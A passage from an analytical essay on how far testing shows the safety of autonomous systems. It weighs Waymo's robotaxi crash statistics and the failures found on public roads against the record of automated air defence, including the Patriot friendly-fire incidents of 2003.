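At least one company has since done something like this. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total at 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the miles came in the next six months. Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so members of the public took part in the experiment.

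Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
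| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

There is now enough data for all three outcomes. The third count is only three, but the upper end of its exact 95% interval is about nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers, if the human figure is right. The exact percentage is less certain, because each crash changes it by nearly two points. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and records a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report. Two more serious cases would lower the reduction to 91%. *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries* (Chu, 2026), a set of slides by a former Waymo employee, put the reduction at 90% at about 200 million miles.

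For deaths, Waymo has covered almost exactly RAND's minimum distance, but it says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not publish deaths as a separate category. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had only about three deaths in that distance. RAND's minimum also requires no deaths, and Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the minimum rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in about ten more months at its recent pace. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take more than 40 years at that pace. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

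Researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. On Waymo's latest figures, it had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

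### The human benchmark and its critics

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so it weights each district by how much Waymo's cars drive there. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

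Waymo's most debatable adjustment is for unreported crashes. The federal road safety agency estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so it probably understates its reductions in those.

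In January 2026, Bloomberg published a feature headlined *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers? We Don't Know*. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes on the idea that robotaxis are safer* points out that much of the data comes from Waymo, and that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research. It adds that Waymo did almost no freeway driving before November 2025, while about a quarter of human driving is on highways and freeways.

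Waymo's data and the benchmark both leave out freeways, so the omission doesn't undermine the comparison, but it does limit the conclusion to city streets. The conclusion is also limited to places without much snow, because none of Waymo's cities in the data gets much. Waymo can't adjust for time of day either, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The objection about independence is more serious, but outsiders have begun to answer it. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* concedes that third-party analysis would be more credible. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published a study of four cities. Safe Home Alabama (2026) reports that the study found Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The IIHS still had to use mileage supplied by Waymo. It counted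 crashes that a person would typically report to the police, including minor ones, so its figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82% or 95%.

Others question which human drivers Waymo is compared with, because an average over all drivers includes drunk people and people in old cars. Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles suggest that the cars' age matters little. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. Comparing Waymo with sober drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

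The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more serious or fatal crashes per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Miller (2026), in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo's figures imply one such crash in about 90 million miles. For the claim to hold, the city's for-hire drivers would have to average more miles than that between such crashes, unless the group counted serious crashes differently.

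Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for driverless car companies other than Waymo, because federal rules make companies report their crashes but not their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe other companies' driverless cars are.

### Three assumptions behind the sums

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that test conditions represent real use, and that the system does not change. These assumptions roughly hold for driverless cars but barely hold for weapons in a long war.

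Independence fails when trials resemble one another. Suppose testers run 300 engagements in groups of 30, at ten sites. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 300 engagements are worth only about 77, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 4%. If ρ is 1, they are worth ten, and the bound is about 26%. A programme that flies the same drone at the same parked tank all week may be close to this.

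Testing in representative conditions matters even more. If a drone completed 3,000 engagements without a failure, only 30 of them in fog, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.1% overall but 10% in fog, because so few of the trials took place there. If the army then fights in a foggy region, the 10% bound is the relevant one.

Software updates break the third assumption. Strictly, the count should start again after each update, because a change that fixes one fault may introduce another. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions and correctly says that dividing them would weaken the statistics. It evaluates each new version by other methods before release, then uses the crash record to check that those methods work.

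Waymo now drives enough to check some outcomes again for each version. At the pace of early 2026, a version that stayed in service for eight weeks would cover about 31 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 117 injury crashes and six or seven crashes with serious injuries or deaths. If the version's injury rate were as high as the human one, the problem would be obvious, and even a rise to the human rate of serious injuries would probably be detectable. But human drivers would average only about a third of a death over the same distance, so the version could be far more deadly than Waymo's record suggests before anyone could tell from the number of deaths.

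New cities, like fog, raise the problem of too few miles. In its September release notes, Waymo (2025) did not compare its cars with human drivers in Atlanta because it had driven too little there. By June 2026 it had covered 8.6 million miles in the city without a serious-injury crash, which its data page shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, so a company no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

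Still, some of Waymo's reliability in Phoenix evidently carried over to San Francisco, a harder city, after several years of preparation. Chu says the company started in Phoenix because of its steady weather, grid of roads and lower pedestrian density, and that each later city brought new rare cases. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix (6.71 against 1.95 per million miles). Waymo's rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco, at 0.67 against 0.56.

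An enemy breaks all three assumptions. If the enemy makes smoke in every engagement, the 10% bound for fog applies. If smoke differs from fog in a way that affects the software, or the enemy invents a new decoy, none of the trials apply and the upper bound on the failure rate is 100%. The enemy will reuse a decoy that works, so failures come in clusters. The army then has to change the software, which makes its earlier trials less relevant.

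San Francisco's cyclists and pedestrians are unpredictable too, but they mostly want to avoid being hit by a self-driving car, and they don't plan together how to defeat its cameras.

Trials are still useful when an enemy is trying to cause failures. Suppose a new decoy fools a drone half the time. Thousands of trials without the decoy would never reveal the problem, but five trials with it would have a 97% chance of doing so. For this kind of failure, a few trials designed by a clever opponent may be more useful than a long clean record against ordinary targets, though it is hard to know which decoy to build.

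### What simulation can add

Even with simulation, testers need live trials to show that failures are rare. If a weapon completes a million simulated engagements without a failure, the 3/n rule gives a bound of three in a million, but only for the conditions simulated. Some share of real engagements may contain a feature that the simulator leaves out. In the worst case, the weapon fails in every one of these, so its real failure rate could be as high as that share. By the same rule, showing that the share is below 1% takes about 300 live engagements in which nothing important is missing from the simulation.

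*TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated episodes of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, and estimated 4,160 crashes per million miles, over 2,000 times its figure for an average human driver. Simulation made it possible to learn this without wrecking any cars. But the program was given the exact objects and traffic lights around it, so the test covered planning but not perception, where many of the errors that matter most in a weapon occur. Simulator errors also matter more when failures are rarer than this. If a program crashed once in 100 million miles, a small mistake in how the simulator modelled other drivers could account for the entire result.

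Engineers can also simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur, then correct for this when they calculate the failure rate. If fog makes up 1% of real uses but 50% of simulated ones, each failure in fog counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This saves a great deal of computing, but the correction requires knowing how common each case really is. Engineers can get that number for fog from weather records, but they have no data on how often a future enemy will use a decoy that does not exist yet.

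Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes, for which it has the least road data. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant, but the sample includes only situations in which human drivers failed, so it can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash in a situation that human drivers handle easily.

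### Scenario tests, near misses and pooled data

Scenario tests put a system through a list of prepared situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results by driving skill, such as responding to a traffic light or to a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. Kalra compares such tests to a learner's driving test, which shows basic skill but doesn't measure how often the driver will crash. To turn scenario results into a failure rate, testers would have to know how often each scenario occurs in practice and assume that the list leaves out nothing important. Failing a scenario is more informative than passing one because it shows a definite fault.

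Near misses provide more data than crashes because they are more common. If a company could count on one crash for every 100 near misses, it could estimate its crash rate from far fewer miles. But the ratio may change when the software changes. A new version might brake more gently and so have fewer recorded near misses while hitting just as many people.

Chu's example of such a measure going wrong is the distance a test car drove before its human driver took over, which some American states focused on. Nervous drivers take over more often than drivers who know how the car behaves, so the distance can increase without any change in the software. An army that counted how often operators cancelled a drone's attacks would have the same problem.

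Pooling lets testers borrow evidence from earlier versions, other cities or similar weapons. One simple Bayesian method counts each borrowed trial as a fraction w of a new one. If a new drone completes n engagements without a failure, its predecessor completed m without a failure, and testers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the 95% upper bound is about:

3/(n + w × m)

Suppose the new drone has had 300 engagements without a failure and the old one had 3,000. The bound is 1% if testers give the old results no weight, 0.5% at a weight of 10%, and 0.09% at full weight. The result depends mainly on the weight, w, which is a judgement about how similar the two drones and their uses are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* covers a similar problem, which insurers face when they price cover for driverless cars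 in a new city. Insurers can correct w as claims come in. An army might reasonably give old flights a high weight when estimating engine failures and almost none when estimating how the software will handle a new kind of camouflage.

### How many live trials a weapon programme can afford

Weapon programmes have far fewer live trials than Waymo has miles. Anduril claims 2,000-odd hours for its Altius drone, which would be about 1,000 flights if each lasted two hours. Even if every flight had gone perfectly, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% per flight, and the launch-tube fault showed that some did not. Most test flights probably don't include an attack. If one in ten did, there would be 100 engagements, and even with no failures the upper bound would be 3% per engagement.

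Money need not be the main obstacle to testing cheap drones. Suppose each live engagement costs $200,000, including the drone, the target and time on the range. Then 300 engagements would cost $60 million and 3,000 would cost $600 million, about 1% of the $55 billion that the US administration requested for its autonomous warfare group. If the weapon is a missile that costs $2 million, 3,000 trials would use $6 billion worth of missiles, so a programme would probably run only a few dozen trials.

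Time is a tighter limit than money. In the earlier example, the enemy introduced a new jammer every eight weeks. To complete 3,000 engagements before the next jammer appeared, testers would have to run about 54 a day, seven days a week, and the results would be out of date as soon as they finished. Completing 300 would take five or six a day, which a well-equipped range might manage. Trials could therefore plausibly support a claim that a cheap drone has a failure rate of no more than 1% in one defined use, but live trials alone probably can't show a rate of 0.1% against an enemy that adapts quickly.

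Testers can collect evidence about recognition faster than about whole attacks. An unarmed drone can fly over a range, classify what it sees and return. Fifty flights over 60 vehicles each would give 3,000 classifications. But classifications from the same flight share the same light and weather, so with a ρ of 0.1 they would count as only about 435 independent ones. If all were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.7% per vehicle, and even that rate could mean many wrong attacks where real targets are rare. Testers would learn more from the same 50 flights if an opposing team moved and disguised the vehicles before each one.

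## What driverless cars revealed only after they reached public roads

Testers can stage only the difficulties they think of. Driverless cars are a good case for judging how much such tests miss, because they moved in stages from empty desert to city streets and failed in new ways as they did.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles:

| Race | Course | Started | Finished |
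|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None; the best covered about 7 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a disused air base, with traffic | 11 | 6 |

In the desert races, the robots followed a list of map positions that DARPA handed out shortly before the start, and they had the track largely to themselves. In 2007 they had to obey California's traffic laws among other robots and cars with human drivers. Despite the traffic, more than half of the starters finished, compared with about a fifth in 2005. But DARPA had already cut 35 semi-finalists to 11, which removed many of the robots most likely to fail. The robots also changed between races, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results came from the course.

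In the 2007 race, MIT's robot collided with Cornell's at low speed while trying to pass it, a failure that the desert courses could hardly have revealed.

Google hired veterans of these races for the project that became Waymo. On public roads, no organiser decided what the cars would meet.

### How robotaxi companies restore some structure

A company that runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis, can't fence off a city, but it can decide where and when its cars drive. Waymo describes its system as Level 4. A Level 4 car does all the driving, but only in restricted areas or conditions, and can stop safely by itself, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

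Weather is one of these conditions. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo failed to stop fully for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, although a robotaxi recall usually means a software update. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo was trying to keep its cars away from floods, much as a factory keeps badly placed parts away from a robot. The new limits were apparently not tight enough, because in May Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas when its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

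Robotaxis also have a safe state of a sort, since they stop when their software can't work out what is happening. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings describes how stopping led to a crash in June 2022 for a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. Halfway through a left turn, the car stopped because it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn across its path. The Prius went straight on and hit it, injuring people in both cars. Stopped robotaxis have also blocked fire engines and ambulances, and 20 Cruise cars once caused a large traffic jam after losing contact with their operations centre.

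The last piece of structure is remote assistance, in which a person somewhere else gives the car information or advice. This works well as long as the cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars each ask a question once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, four or five people could roughly keep up. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights and each car asks every three minutes, the company would need about 167 people. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos halted during a blackout and gridlocked the city. Cummings says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that the cars were waiting for their remote operators.

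Cummings concludes that no company operates a truly self-driving car and that any claim that AI drives better than people is therefore false, which goes too far. Waymo's low injury rate depends on the cars, the service limits and the remote staff together, just as a factory robot's output depends partly on the workers who clear its faults. The rate is therefore weak evidence about the software alone, but passengers and pedestrians are still safer if the service as a whole has fewer crashes.

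### Crashes that developers did not expect

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA if they happen while the automation is driving. Using these reports, Cummings divides driverless cars' crashes in California in 2023 into four kinds:

| Kind of crash | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle behind runs into it |
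| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A pedestrian suddenly lands in the car's path |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car detects a cyclist but takes an unsafe path around her |

The shares come from an analysis that Cummings published with Bauchwitz in 2024. Her 2026 paper doesn't give the number of crashes or the rules for sorting them, so the shares may be imprecise, especially the smaller ones. If planning mistakes caused seven out of 100 crashes, for example, their true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

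Cummings argues that developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes. She says the other two kinds of failure, which account for 83% of the crashes, emerged only after years of testing, when companies put the cars on public roads.

This is probably too strong. Cummings herself writes that researchers have long known that sensors and software can detect obstacles that don't exist, and no developer can have believed that other people always behave as expected. More plausibly, developers misjudged how often these problems would cause crashes, and what kind. A car that brakes for a shadow on an empty test track may just look overcautious, because there is no car behind to hit it.

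A failure can depend on very specific circumstances. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the length of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the laser readings that located it correctly. A single test with an articulated bus might have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of that case in advance.

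Another problem with the largest category is that being hit from behind doesn't prove that a driverless car braked for nothing. It may have braked for a real hazard, or the driver behind may have been looking at a phone. To establish a false detection, an investigator would have to use the car's sensor records to compare what the software detected with what was actually there.

Cummings contrasts the 50% share with about 30% for human drivers. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, notes an even higher earlier figure for California, where another vehicle hit the automated car from behind in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode. But a high share can be a sign of good driving. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them another vehicle hits them from behind. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet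 that halves those 30 and avoids 80% of the other 70 will have 29 crashes, and will be hit from behind in 15 of them, or 52%.

A rate per mile would be better evidence. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. That comparison is difficult because companies report minor bumps that human drivers often don't. More recently, Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers, which suggests that the problem is now smaller, at least for that company and for crashes that cause injuries.

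Cars do sometimes brake for nothing. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this from owners of two Tesla models, whose drivers could see that the road was clear. But these cars had driver assistance and were not driverless, so we can't tell from the complaints what share of driverless cars' crashes has the same cause.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cummings's main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. It then moved towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

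According to Cummings, the software predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, but the car sped up instead of slowing down or sounding its horn. If this is right, a cautious driver might have avoided her altogether. Most human drivers, even if startled, would also have known that they had just hit someone and would have stayed where they were.

Cummings says the software "forgot" the woman once she was out of sight, because computer vision has no memory. Cruise gave a narrower explanation when it recalled 950 cars the following month. It said the software had registered the crash as a side impact and was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic. Pulling over is usually safe, but it was dangerous with a person under the car.

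If the software only mishandled one kind of impact, engineers can correct it in a few weeks, as Cruise did. But if it generally loses track of people it can no longer detect, the same weakness will cause other accidents that look quite different. A Waymo recall in November 2026 gives some support to this broader explanation. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of him, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

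The Cruise case also exposed a weakness in compulsory reporting. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that staff had tried to play regulators the full video over poor internet connections, but had not told them about the dragging. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. A regulator relying on those reports would have learned of a collision that another driver started, but not of the dragging, which was the failure that most needed fixing.

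### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the children are clear. Waymo's cars often stopped but drove on too soon.

The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for school buses, but also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and then drive past it to get out of the way. A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced the fault, so the tens of millions of miles Waymo's cars had driven before then could not have revealed it.

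NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Austin's school district eventually documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the road. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined the district's request to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December.

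The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB has reconstructed one from 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out and students were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

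The same violation had at least two causes. On 12 January, the software cautiously sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. An engineer who looked only for the original fault, a car trying to unblock a bus, might have concluded that the update had worked.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after the supposed remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

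It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars commit these violations more or less often than human drivers. School Bus Fleet notes that Austin recorded thousands of them in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, but they also encounter far more school buses. To support its claim that it does better, Waymo would need to show violations per encounter for both its cars and human drivers.

### Construction zones on freeways

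The most revealing failures of 2026 came after Waymo expanded onto freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which includes Waymo's chronology, lists 13 times in spring 2026 when Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones.

Six of these were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or, in another conflict of priorities, put avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of it. Because every car runs the same software, several should be expected to make the same mistake on the same day.

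Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software, and began returning them on 25 June. On 5 November three Waymos entered another active construction zone, on US Route 101. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped freeway operations across the country. On 19 November it filed a new recall for closed lanes, along with the one for police hand signals. The number of vehicles was 4,488, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

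There is too little evidence to tell whether the June update helped. The recall report lists events on three days in roughly the first 27 weeks of freeway driving, or about one such day every nine weeks. At that rate, the 19 weeks after Waymo's return would have included about two more, but there was only one. Waymo was also driving more by then, so its rate per mile may have fallen.

Waymo says none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or injury, so they don't appear in its injury statistics, however dangerous they were for the road crews. A fleet can have a much better crash record than human drivers and still have a fault that might one day kill several people at once.

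### Whether experience on the road finds and repairs failures

Cummings concludes that tests, and above all simulations, miss latent failure modes. The record supports her, but most of these failures happened in foreseeable situations. Learner drivers have to study how to deal with school buses, floods, road works and police officers directing traffic, and Waymo's engineers surely considered them too. The engineers didn't know, however, that the software would fail in some versions of these situations, after an update, or when two rules conflicted.

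The more hopeful lesson is that companies can expand gradually, report what goes wrong and fix it. A simple model shows how both lessons can be partly right. Suppose a fleet's software has 1,000 latent failure modes, and each causes one failure per 100 million miles on average, so together they cause one every 100,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers repair each failure mode perfectly once it appears. After 10 million miles, they will have found only about 95 of them, and the fleet will still fail about every 110,000 miles. After 271 million miles, roughly what Waymo had driven by June 2026, they will have found about 933, and the roughly 67 still unknown will cause a failure about every 1.5 million miles.

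The model is too favorable to the companies because it assumes that every repair works and that no update adds a fault. An update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and violations continued after the repair. Waymo's record is therefore stronger evidence that driving on real roads reveals failures than that companies repair them quickly.

Reporting has also been too patchy to fully support the hopeful lesson. The federal rule that Cummings relies on covers crashes, but most of the school-bus and construction-zone failures weren't crashes. Much of the evidence came from school-bus cameras, passengers and videos on social media. Cummings adds that sharing accident reports helped airlines solve their problems with automation in the 1990s, but that driverless-car companies do not share what they learn from crashes with one another. One company may therefore have to repeat another's accidents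 to learn from them.

Still, gradual expansion limited the harm. When Waymo's cars had problems on freeways, California could ban them there and let them keep running on ordinary streets, where their record was good. A defined operating envelope should work this way, although the regulator imposed the ban only after three rounds of incidents.

### Conditions that would be missing in war

Waymo's failures came to light partly because other people were watching. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film every vehicle passing their stop arms, and the school district had good reason to complain. Behind enemy lines there may be no such cameras, and the only witnesses to a mistaken strike may be people whom the weapon's makers can't reach or are inclined to disbelieve. Cummings points out that armed forces also tend to keep their failures secret.

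Most of the early failures on the road were survivable as well. A robotaxi can pass dozens of stopped school buses before it hits a child, which gives engineers time to notice the fault. A comparable fault in an autonomous weapon may make it fire at a bus the first time the fault occurs, before engineers can notice it.

A taxi company also loses much less by pausing than an army would. Waymo could take its cars off every American freeway in November and lose little more than time and fares. An army that grounded its interceptors for four months would leave towns undefended, so its commanders would be under pressure to keep using a weapon they knew was faulty. No outside regulator could overrule them as California overruled Waymo, because the armed forces approve their own weapons.

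Waymo also decided how quickly to expose its cars to new conditions. It started in a city where driving was easy and added freeways only after years on ordinary streets. An army may be able to introduce a new weapon this gradually in peacetime, but not against an enemy that can respond to each fix with a new decoy.

An army could supply some of the missing conditions before a war. It might fly unarmed drones over its own towns and roads for years, have them classify everything they record, and give the recordings to an independent office to check. This would probably expose many failures like the one with the articulated bus, where an ordinary object takes a form nobody had thought to test. It would be much less useful for finding failures caused by objects an enemy had disguised.

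## Whether limits and human supervisors contain failures: the record of automated air defence

Armed forces have decades of experience with autonomous weapons in one field, air defence. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) names two American systems that can use lethal force by themselves: Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles, and Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar, which protects bases. Hall, an autonomy analyst for the US Joint Staff, thinks the record of such systems shows a need for safeguards against civilian deaths, friendly fire and accidental escalation. Armed forces mostly rely on two safeguards, limits on use and human supervision, which have not worked equally well.

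### Why ship guns suit automation

Phalanx finds objects by radar and measures their speed and course. A missile attacking a ship is very fast and on course to hit it, and few other objects are both. An airliner passes high overhead, and a fishing boat is far too slow. The gun can therefore select targets using these measurements, without having to recognise what anything looks like. An enemy can change a missile's appearance, but slowing it down or diverting it would make it less dangerous to the ship.

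The gun also has a range of a few kilometres at most, so a mistake can harm only what is close to the ship. Crews need automatic mode only while an attack is likely, which leaves less time for a harmless object to match the gun's targeting rule.

A crew is also on watch, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a sailor has little chance of noticing an error and stopping the gun. The crew can do more before switching the gun to automatic, by checking that no friendly helicopter is nearby. The safety of these guns probably depends more on the limits than on anyone's ability to interrupt an engagement.

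### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, covers a much larger area and has to tell several kinds of target apart. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an engineer at the main contractor told him the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, but Patriot works lower down, in airspace that may be full of them.

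When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, but crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to control each step. Hawley writes that the Army was complacent after the war, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and then cut its crews' training and experience. He warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992.

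Another Patriot failure in that war shows why the length of use matters. A battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority. They doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long, but nobody enforced a limit on how long it ran.

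### The three incidents of 2003

When American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) notes that a person still had to approve the shot. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

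The British inquiry found many contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted kind of IFF because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little idea what else was in the air. The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have.

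The crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, hitting a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Nobody died. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, does not describe how Patriot classified the F-16 or how the crew responded, so it is unclear how close the battery came to firing.

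After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone would check before it fired. On 2 April Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He was on a bombing run, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

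Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found nothing, and locked on to the nearest aircraft. Scharre treats this only as a possibility, because Army investigators had not established why the interceptor hit the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

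The standby rule was a sensible response to the first accident, but it helped to cause the second because the officer did not know or had forgotten that "ready" meant "fire". The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then forbade them to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The restriction did no harm in 2003 because, by luck, no more missiles came.

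### Why a very rare error became likely

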